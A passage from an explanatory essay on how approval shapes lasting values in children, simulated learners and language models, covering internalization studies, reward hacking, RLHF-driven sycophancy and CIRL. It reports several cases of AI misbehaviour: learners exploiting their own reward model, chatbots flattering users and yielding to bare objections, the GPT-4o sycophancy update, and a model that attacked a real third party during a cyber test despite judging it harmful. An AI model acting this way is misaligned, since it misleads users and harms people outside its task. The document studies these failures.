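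The strong prior makes the robot slower to correct a mistaken caregiver, but it also makes it harder for a plausible stranger to win the robot over. Suppose a swindler visits, gets ten easy questions right and then tells the robot to leave the back door unlocked, while the grandmother tells it to lock up. If the robot started with equal priors and had not yet checked anything the grandmother said, it would give the swindler a 92% chance of being right. With the strong prior, it would give him about 37%.

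Both calculations depend on the robot having an independent way to check the answers. If it instead counted the more trusted person's answer as correct whenever the two disagreed, each disagreement would add a success to the grandmother's record and a failure to the nurse's. After ten disagreements, the nurse's estimate would be 1/12, even though the robot had not tested any of the answers.

### Agents that choose when to copy

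*Why Copy Others?* (2010), by Luke Rendell and colleagues, describes a computer tournament in which 104 entrants wrote strategies for simulated agents. Each agent could try 100 behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round it could try a new behaviour, watch another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. Agents that watched sometimes got the behaviour or its payoff wrong.

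The winning strategy learned almost entirely by watching others, and gave less weight to older information. Copying worked well because the agents it watched were acting for their own benefit and used the best behaviour they knew. They had already rejected most of the bad options, so the copier did not have to judge anyone.

This offers a robot some protection, since copying what people do for themselves is usually safer than believing what they say. The grandmother eats the chicken too, so she is unlikely to be poisoning it deliberately. But she may never connect a stomach ache with the sink, and someone who wanted to mislead the robot could fake the behavior it copies.

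Agents can also learn when to do without a teacher. In the study by Ndousse and colleagues discussed earlier, agents that trained partly beside experts and partly alone learned skills from the experts that they could use by themselves, and they did better alone than agents that had always trained alone. Like the agents in the tournament, they received a score that did not depend on the teacher's opinion. A robot rewarded only by its caregiver's approval has no such score, so rinsing chicken counts as correct whenever the caregiver approves of it.

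### Whoever holds the caregiver's place

A learner that knows nothing has to start by trusting someone it cannot yet assess. Three-year-olds do this with their own teacher, and rat pups do it with a mother who hurts them. The learner has to keep trusting despite ordinary mistakes, or a child would stop learning from its parents the first time one of them called a whale a fish. But anyone who takes the caregiver's place can exploit the same trust.

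Someone could impersonate the grandmother by imitating her voice or logging into her account. The robot attaches its prior to whatever it uses to recognize her, so the impostor starts with credit for 95 right answers out of 100. If every claim the impostor makes is false, the robot's estimate falls to 0.5 after 90 lies if it can check them all, or after about 900 if it can check only one in ten.

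An impostor may be able to gain some of a robot's trust by befriending its owner, without pretending to be the caregiver. If the robot treated its owner's friends the way the infants treated the puppet their parent had imitated, it would extend some trust to anyone the owner was friendly with.

Children usually have several caregivers, who can contradict one another, and by four or five they compare what adults tell them with what they already know. A household robot might lack these protections. An engineer could copy them by giving the robot several teachers and having it rely less on its initial trust as it gains ways to check them. This would help with facts, such as how bacteria spread, but much less with values, because the robot can count how often the grandmother was right about rice but has no similar way to check whether she was right about how to treat a guest.

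## How approval becomes a lasting value

A child cannot check whether a parent is right about how to treat guests. Most children adopt the parent's rule anyway, and many follow it even when the parent is out of the room. Psychologists study this step, called internalization, by giving children a rule, leaving them alone and filming what they do.

### Following a rule alone

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months. At each age, the mother told the child not to touch very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach, and asked the child to tidy up many other toys.

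The researchers distinguished two ways of obeying. In committed compliance, the child seems to adopt the mother's aim. The child moves from one pile of toys to the next without a reminder, or looks at the shelf, says "no touch" and turns away. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only while the mother keeps up the pressure, and soon goes back to the shelf.

The mother then repeated the rule about the shelf, gave the child a dull sorting task and went next door for eight minutes. To make the test harder, a woman the child did not know came in, played with the forbidden toys for a minute and left. At 33 and 45 months, the child also had five minutes alone to finish tidying up.

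Children who showed more committed compliance with their mothers tended to follow the rules better when alone. Twelve of the 24 correlations between the two were statistically significant. None of the 24 correlations for situational compliance was significantly positive, and two were significantly negative. At 45 months, the correlation between tidying eagerly with the mother and tidying eagerly alone was 0.44, so each accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other.

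Perhaps some children left the toys on the shelf alone, whether or not their mother was there, because the toys didn't interest them much. The link remained when the researchers controlled for how often each child paid attention to those toys, but their analysis of tidying had no comparable control for how much a child liked to tidy.

Children who willingly left the toys alone were hardly any more likely to tidy up willingly. At 45 months, they showed committed compliance in 85% of the half-minutes in which they were attending to the forbidden toys, but in only 29% of those they spent tidying. Children who willingly obeyed their mother were only slightly more cooperative with the experimenter (a correlation of 0.23 at 33 months). At this age, children seem to internalize particular kinds of rule rather than a general wish to be good. Likewise, a machine that had internalized one rule might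 have learned nothing about other rules.

The children were alone for only eight minutes, with their mothers behind a door and the instructions still fresh, so this is a modest test of whether a value lasts. The families were also volunteers, and 97% of the mothers were White. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, which used data on 1,364 American children, describes a similar progression from situational to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. But *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a 2018 meta-analysis, notes that it can be hard for an observer to tell why a child is complying.

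### Why the same parenting works differently

The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, thought that a child builds an "internal working model" of the caregiver, a set of expectations about how the caregiver will respond and whether the child can count on being looked after. The child carries these expectations into situations where the caregiver is absent, which could explain how the relationship continues to affect behaviour. Bowlby's idea does not explain how the child comes to care about a particular rule, such as leaving the stove alone.

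A secure attachment might help a child keep rules by improving self-control. Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013), in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, studied 82 German children. Mothers rated how secure their child's attachment was and how well the child kept rules, confessed and made amends. The children took a test of how well they could stop themselves from acting. Securely attached children did better on the test, and children who did better kept rules better. A child may want to obey and still reach for the stove, so a lapse does not always show that the value is missing. But the mothers rated both attachment and rule-keeping, and a mother who thinks highly of her child may rate both generously.

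In 1994, the psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that disciplined children internalize a parent's message only if they understand it correctly and then accept it. Shouting gets a child's attention but can make the child resent the message. A gentle hint doesn't cause resentment, but the child may not understand it. On this view, no method of discipline is best for every child.

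Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, found some support for this. The study measured the fearfulness of 103 children aged two to three and the parenting they received, then measured conscience in most of them at four and five. Among children who had been fearful toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience at four. Among fearless children, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted a stronger conscience at both ages. Kochanska suggests that gentle discipline makes a fearful child just anxious enough to learn, but barely affects a fearless one, who needs a good relationship as a reason to cooperate. The evidence was weaker at five, and the groups were small because about a hundred children were divided by temperament.

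Psychologists use the term callous-unemotional traits for a child's lack of guilt or concern for other people. Evidence suggests that warmth helps children with these traits, which would be unlikely if children internalized rules only because they feared disapproval. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of research on early conduct problems, describes a study in which children with many of these traits had fewer later conduct problems if they and their mothers responded well to each other. The study did not find this link in children with fewer such traits. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood*, a 2021 study, found that parental warmth at ages three to six predicted a stronger conscience a year later, which in turn predicted fewer psychopathic traits the year after that. Warmth predicted conscience somewhat better in fearless children, but this difference was only marginally significant.

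All of these studies are correlational, and the child may also affect the parent. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems*, a 2024 study of Spanish children, suggests that fearless children evoke harsher and less affectionate parenting. Parents and children also share genes, so a parent who feels little empathy may be cold towards a child who has inherited the same tendency and might have developed a weak conscience in any home. Kochanska and colleagues found that the link between committed compliance and following rules when alone held after controlling for how forcefully mothers used their power, but this does not rule out a genetic explanation. Adoption studies, or experiments that randomly assign parents to training, can better separate these causes.

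In humans, internalization tends to accompany willing cooperation and warm relationships, but the evidence does not show that a drive for approval produces it. Researchers can test this more directly in an artificial learner by removing one part of the learner and running the experiment again.

### A learner that supplies its own approval

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did this with the learner, mentioned earlier, that walked to a square because a caregiver rewarded it for arriving. They add the caregiver's rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the learner's total reward, or utility, is

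U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, including a penalty for effort. R_s is the social reward from the caregiver, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is away. R_i comes from the internal social reward (ISR) model, a network that learns to predict R_s while the caregiver is present. When the caregiver leaves, this prediction replaces R_s.

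In the main experiment, the learner moves around a 5-by-5 grid. The caregiver gives it 0.4 for reaching a goal square, and each forward move subtracts 0.045. With the caregiver present, a trip to a goal four moves away therefore yields 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. The longest direct trip in an open grid of this size takes eight moves, which lose 0.36, so walking directly to the goal always leaves a net gain.

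After the caregiver leaves, a learner with no ISR model gets no reward at the goal. The trip now earns −0.18 in total, so the learner would do better to stay where it is. It keeps going at first because it still expects 0.4 at the goal. If each unrewarded trip lowers this expectation by a tenth of its current value, after eight trips it falls below the 0.18 the learner loses by walking there, and the learner stops going. It still remembers the way, but has correctly learned that the trip is no longer worth making by its own reward.

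With a good ISR model, the learner gives itself a reward of about 0.4 at the goal, so the trip still earns about 0.22 and the learner keeps going. The ISR model learns only from the caregiver's feedback, so the caregiver's absence does not teach it that the goal has become worthless.

For this to work, the learner has to know when the caregiver is away. Suppose the grandmother is in the kitchen but absorbed in a newspaper while her robot puts away the dishes. The robot sets P to 1 because she is there, and R_s is 0 because she says nothing. It would then gradually learn not to put them away, even though its ISR model would have rewarded it for this in an empty room. A robot would need to distinguish a caregiver who sees something and doesn't care from one who isn't looking.

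The ISR model also helped the learner in unfamiliar surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the learner with one obstacle in the grid and tested it with five. Because the learner rewards itself for reaching the goal, it has an incentive to find a way around the new obstacles, whereas following a memorized route would make it walk into them.

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, also studied what happens when a teacher leaves. Their learners searched for rewards in a larger grid beside an expert for ten rounds, then alone for ten more. Some learners gave extra value to the actions they saw the expert take, and they did as well after the expert left as before. Others were biased towards moving closer to the expert. Of these, the learners that built no map of their surroundings did worse after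 the expert left than learners that had always been alone, while those that built one kept improving and ended up doing best of all. Staying near a caregiver can therefore be a good way to learn, provided the learner uses the time to find out how things work.

The grid in this study contained real rewards, so a learner could correct its mistakes after the expert left. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the extra values learners had taken from the expert could lead them to the wrong place, but learners with a map recovered. A learner that depends on its ISR model gets no such correction if the caregiver never returns.

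### Helping when it costs something

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether a learner could internalize helping. In a task with a boulder and a second agent, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping the other agent, and the ISR model kept the learner helping after the caregiver left. Helping is closer to a moral value than walking to a square, because it benefits someone else. But the learner helps because its ISR model predicts approval, and it would presumably have learned to hinder the other agent if the caregiver had rewarded that.

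An agent might instead learn to value another's success without any caregiver. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate what it would have earned in the place of the others it observes. These estimates become part of its motivation. This works less well if the agents want different things, since an agent that loves apples would be pleased when one that hates them receives some. The model can also have gaps, because an agent that spends all its time cleaning may stop getting rewards from apples and so have too little experience to judge what an apple is worth to another agent.

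### Does anything like this happen in people?

The ISR model shows that a learner could internalize approval by predicting it, but not that children do so. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a simpler process, conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes with a reward becomes rewarding itself. In a 2005 experiment, rats learned that a visual cue was followed by sugar water. Researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so they no longer wanted the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. They had come to want the cue for its own sake, much as a child might come to want a tidy room after years of praise for tidying.

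A standard formula for this kind of learning is

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

where V is the value of the cue, R is the reward that follows it and α is the learning rate. If the reward stops, R is 0 and the cue's value shrinks a little each time it appears. With α at 0.1, it loses about two thirds of its value in ten trials. Animals do stop working for such cues eventually, though in related experiments a response that had died out in one place came back in another.

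Human values seem to last long after parents stop praising their children for behavior such as sharing. Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them in adulthood. Other people's approval may sustain some of these values. An internal reward that does not weaken when the caregiver is absent would also explain why they last, and people may experience such a reward partly as pride.

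Conditioned reinforcement also has trouble explaining how children acquire abstract values, since experiments on it use lights and tones. Rigoli suggests that a child who has learned to enjoy religious services, traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer that what these have in common is respect for tradition, and then apply it to new situations. Rigoli acknowledges that this is speculative. The toddlers who left the toys on the shelf alone but would not tidy up had apparently not generalized in this way yet.

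### When the learner pleases itself

The quality of the ISR model depends on the feedback it learned from. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner increased its internal reward by moving in loops and reached the goal less often. This is a form of reward hacking in which the learner exploits its own model of what the caregiver wants.

A small error is enough to cause this. Suppose the ISR model wrongly gives the learner 0.06 for each forward move along one wall, which leaves a gain of 0.015 after the penalty for moving. Reaching a goal four moves away earns 0.22 after penalties. If that also ends the round, the learner can earn more by pacing along the wall for 15 moves, and still more by continuing. The error is less than a sixth of the goal's reward before penalties, but the learner can collect it repeatedly.

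This problem would be hard to notice from the learner's internal reward, which goes up. A household robot in this state might straighten the same cushion all afternoon while scoring well on its own measure. Language model developers train their models against a similar learned predictor of human ratings and run into similar problems.

On Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's account, a learner is ready for independence when its internal reward can replace the caregiver's. Good behaviour in front of the caregiver does not show this, because the caregiver's reward drives it. The learner without an ISR model behaved well until the caregiver left. Similarly, mothers who watched only whether their children obeyed would have been unable to tell committed from situational compliance, since both look like obedience while the mother is in the room.

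Checking that the ISR model predicts past approval accurately is not enough either, because a learner seeks whatever the model rewards most. It will tend to find the few situations where the model rewards it far too much, even if the model is right nearly everywhere else. A better test would be for the caregiver to let the learner act on its internal reward for a while, as the mothers did by going next door, and secretly score what it does. If its internal reward rises while the caregiver's score falls, it is not ready. Passing the test would still be only weak evidence of how the learner would act in situations that never came up.

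The caregiver could also come back from time to time. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which an agent gets frequent feedback from several evaluators, some of whom may be unreliable, and an occasional spot-check that it can trust. The spot-checks are too rare to teach the agent its task, so it uses them to decide whose feedback to believe. A learner could audit its ISR model in the same way, but somebody would have to supply the trustworthy checks.

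### Approving of a step or of the goal

Even a learner that predicts approval perfectly can misunderstand the reason for it. A caregiver may approve of something because it is good in itself or because it leads to something good, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the learner needs to tell these apart. If a parent praises a child for getting out the saucepan, the child usually understands that this is good because it helps make dinner, but an ISR model might learn only that getting out saucepans is good.

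People do praise steps in this way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without going into the garden. After each move, participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses for a six-step loop that led up the path, back through the garden and round to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20. A dog that only wanted treats would have walked in circles and never gone into the house. Seventeen people rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

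In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave feedback that added up to a positive total over the loop. Ho and colleagues think that people use praise to tell the learner it did the right thing, and expect it to understand this.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a learner that treats praise as information about what the teacher wants. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which of the behaviours the teacher might want best explains the feedback. For example, if teachers praise correct steps 90% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time, one "good dog" multiplies by nine the odds that the step was correct. The learner has no reason to walk in circles to earn more praise, because it gains nothing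 from hearing the same praise twice.

This solves the problem of loops but gives up some of what made the ISR model useful. A dog that knows the right step from each square on the path may not know what the path is for, and would be stuck if somebody blocked the path. To find another way, it would have to infer that the teacher wants it in the house.

That inference is difficult because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later, which is also why an agent got stuck at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she is eating them for her health, she might be happier with a healthier ice cream. The paper proves that the usual method of learning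 rewards from people's choices between clips can mistake long-run value for reward. If each clip shows a single step, and people judge it by how good the future looks afterwards, then with enough data the learned reward is exactly the long-run value of each state, plus a constant.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this mistake does most damage when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step towards it is easy to repeat but unpleasant in itself. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned from the therapists' choices might find a minute's resistance rewarding and ask for it at every session. It would have no reason to move on, because a cured patient stops coming. The same mistake could keep an AI from shutting down. If it got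 approval for each step towards switching itself off, it might keep taking those steps without ever finishing.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed mathematically that a designer can reward progress safely, without encouraging loops, by taking the same amount away when the learner goes backwards (with a small adjustment if later rewards count for less). A dog that earned 0.5 for each step towards the house and lost 0.5 for each step away would gain nothing from a loop. However, the designer has to know what counts as progress, and the people in the dog experiments mostly did not take back enough.

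Parents can also explain what a rule is for, which helps the child understand the message, the first of Grusec and Goodnow's conditions. Parents praise a toddler for keeping away from the stove because they don't want the child to get burned. A child who learned only to predict that praise would still feel good about avoiding the stove at 15, even though the parents would now like the child to help cook.

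## Language models trained on approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have learned from approval on a far larger scale than any simulated learner on a grid. Their developers collect people's ratings of answers and train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use this method to make chatbots more helpful, but many researchers blame it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what pleases them instead of what is true or useful.

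### From ratings to a reward

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers. Ratings usually come in after that, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
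2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The formula is the one described earlier for clips of an agent's behaviour.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much.

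Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. In an idealized version of the third step, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

p(y) · e^(βr(y))

where p(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose the grandmother asks a chatbot to confirm that rinsing chicken makes it cleaner. Before RLHF, the chatbot agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, the reward model will score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher, and each unit of β will multiply the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The chatbot will then agree 59% of the time with β at 3, and 76% with β at 5. A chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time before RLHF would rise to just 3%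 with β at 3, so the effect is much smaller for a model that already gives the correct answer reliably.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions on which the user held a wrong view, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. For these questions, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy, and the effect grew with the number of answers. For the other questions, the same procedure produced more corrections.

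### How far raters resemble a caregiver

The reward model substitutes for absent people much as the ISR model does, and training can exploit the same weakness in both. But a chatbot's situation differs from a child's in several ways.

A toddler learns from a parent's frown that the stove is off limits. A base model has already been trained on many warnings about stoves, along with advice columns, court judgments and complaints about rude guests, and has picked up some sense of whom to believe. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that a professor's claim shifts a base model's answer more than the same claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". RLHF therefore mostly selects among behaviors the model is already capable of.

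The raters are also strangers whom the model did not choose. A five-year-old trusts a teacher less after she calls a spoon a duck, but ordinary RLHF counts every rating equally, so only the developers choose whose judgment shapes the model. Their choice seems to affect how strongly the ratings favor agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one, paid workers rated answers as if they had asked the questions themselves. They preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, which drew on people in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

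The differences were larger when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers, still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the raters in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

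Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this. If they are right, the grandmother would be a worse judge of the chatbot's answer about chicken than a stranger would.

A chatbot usually receives no reward once it is in use. It keeps giving the kind of answer that raters liked because its developers have stopped training it, much as the curious agents kept approaching their companions after researchers froze their learning. RLHF can make a chatbot behave as if it wanted approval without giving it a lasting drive to seek it.

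### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It published no figures on how much the thumbs signal contributed.

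Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers people liked.

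OpenAI had also ruled out sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, called it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the goals OpenAI wanted.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Early studies disagreed about whether training on approval was to blame for sycophancy in general, as it seemed to be in the GPT-4o case. According to Yao and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF made little difference. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five chatbots and traced it to ratings, because people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026)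 cites another early experiment, in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?"

Yao and colleagues think these studies were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, some before and some after the later stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. They first measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer to a particular wrong one:

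lead = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the wrong answer)

They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how much the lead shrank, which they call the push. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and B a probability of 10%, for a lead of ln 8, or 2.1. If the suggestion changes these probabilities to 50% and 25%, the model keeps its answer, but its lead falls to 0.7, a push of 1.4. The same push would make a model that started at 60% and 30%, with a lead of only 0.7, switch to B. Counting how often models switch therefore doesn't distinguish models that weigh suggestions well from models that are just very confident.

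Base models already gave weight to the suggestion when it came with the question. Later training stages made models more confident, so they switched less often, but the same suggestion influenced them no less.

The result changed when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had little confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the user named a wrong answer, models that had gone through the later training stages switched to it on 61–100% of questions. Several switched almost as often when they had been confident as when they had not.

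This suggests that post-training teaches models to give way to disapproval, even when it comes with no argument. It does not show that ratings are the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example answers gave way most often, and training on preferences reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage of post-training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with three small open models and three tests of sycophancy. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as the finished models were. Across the nine comparisons, preference training raised sycophancy in four (by an average of 4.2 percentage points), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. In the test of opinions, where 50% would be neutral, the base models sided with the user about 72% of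 the time and the finished models more than 90%.

The two studies conflict over base models. Yang and colleagues found that the base model of Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers 59% of the time, while Yao and colleagues found that the same model did so no more than 20% of the time at any level of confidence. Yang and colleagues challenged the models with increasingly forceful rebuttals that included reasons and citations, so a base model may yield to an argument but not to a bare objection. The difference may also arise because they used other models to judge written answers, and base models often write badly formed ones.

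Neither study completely rules out training on approval as a cause of flattery. The small models imitated example answers, many of them written by larger models that had been through preference training, and may have picked up flattery from those answers. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the companies with the largest models do not release the intermediate versions.

Information about the user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with somebody who is right is not sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A household robot would know far more about its owner than a short description contains, which could make it more inclined to tell the grandmother what she wants to hear.

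### Knowing that something is wrong

A model that drops a correct answer had the knowledge to keep it, and a model can similarly act in seriously harmful ways despite knowing better. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people uninvolved in the test. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its usual cyber safeguards.

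In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation without access to the real internet. They added more and more information to the model's working notes showing that the person it was targeting was real and unconnected with the test. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task with the same notes, it attacked as often as before. Of the seven models in the study, six frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm.

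The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Mythos 5 also often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that the person was simulated, so it may not have been applying the judgement it gave when questioned. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

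The incident shows that a model's answers about right and wrong are weak evidence of how it will behave, but not that approval training caused the attack. To avoid this problem with children, Kochanska and colleagues left them alone with the forbidden toys instead of asking them to recite the rule.

### What approval adds, and what can restrain it

Defenders of RLHF can reply that approval also made these models helpful, but the evidence reviewed here is fairly thin. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down is a useful signal because it usually means something went wrong, but gives no figures. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues offers better support, because the reward models favoured correcting the user on most questions. But some of the improvement comes before anyone rates an answer. Yang and colleagues found many incoherent replies from base models and few from models trained to imitate examples.

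Written principles, another proposed safeguard, do not reliably limit the effects of training on approval. The Model Spec did not prevent the GPT-4o update, because a principle has little effect if training rewards something else. A direct instruction worked better on Mythos 5. The model attacked in every run in which it had the fullest information about the person it was targeting. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is still far too many for a machine with that much power to do harm.

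Written principles can also make sycophancy worse. Developers sometimes have a language model, instead of people, rate answers against such principles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that might lead this kind of judge to reward agreement, and identified empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, among others. When they trained a small model with principles that emphasized these values, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the principles played them down. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

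*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that ratings cannot avoid this problem, because a choice between two answers does not show whether the preferred one was better or only more agreeable. It also argues that telling models what not to do works better. The paper proposes an explanation for earlier results but reports no new measurements. In the five-country ratings, raters showed almost no preference for agreeable answers, which counts against the paper's strongest claim.

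Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the chicken example, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the chatbot agreeing with the grandmother 30% of the time, as it did before RLHF. Earlier researchers found that such a penalty reduces sycophancy, but it requires a reliable way to detect when a model endorses a false belief.

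Rewards that do not depend on anyone's opinion may not solve this problem either. Rewarding correct mathematics, for example, does not train a model to disagree with users about politics. The last stage of OLMo 3's training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues found that this stage raised the model's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, more than any other stage did.

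Chatbots are a poor test of whether approval could give a learner its values, because they had absorbed human norms from text before anyone rated them. A robot that started with only a caregiver-directed drive would have to learn those norms as well. Like a chatbot, it would be trained toward the wrong behavior whenever its caregiver approved of it. But a parent, unlike most raters, sees how things turn out. OpenAI admitted, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", whereas a parent who enjoys a child's flattery at first may see through it within days. Time helps only if the caregiver can connect the result with its cause, though, and a grandmother may rinse raw chicken for decades without realizing that this spreads bacteria.

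## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: serving a person whose goals are unknown

If the grandmother praises a chatbot for telling her that rinsing chicken makes it cleaner, training on approval counts the answer as a success. A robot could instead aim to give her what she actually wants, which is probably a healthy family. Her praise would then be evidence, sometimes weak, of what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game between a person and a robot, known as CIRL or an assistance game.

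Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has two drawbacks here. A robot that sees a person reach for coffee every morning might infer that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself. CIRL gives the robot the fixed goal of maximizing the person's reward, so it makes coffee for her. The older method also assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a robot would often slow down or show it where things are.

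### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the person's real goal
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share
- a probability distribution P₀(s, θ) over starting states and goals, which both players know
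- a discount factor γ

Suppose the grandmother wants either soup or a sandwich, and θ is the meal she wants. The state is the food prepared so far, and the reward is 1 if the two of them finish the right meal and 0 otherwise. Only she knows θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot does not see the reward, so it learns about θ by watching her. It keeps a belief b(θ), the probability it gives to each meal, and updates it with Bayes' rule, like the robot that watched people dry dishes:

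b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(aᴴ | s, θ)

The human and the robot both try to maximize the same expected sum of discounted rewards. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because the robot is more useful once it knows what she wants. The designer does not have to reward teaching or learning separately.

### One planner instead of two

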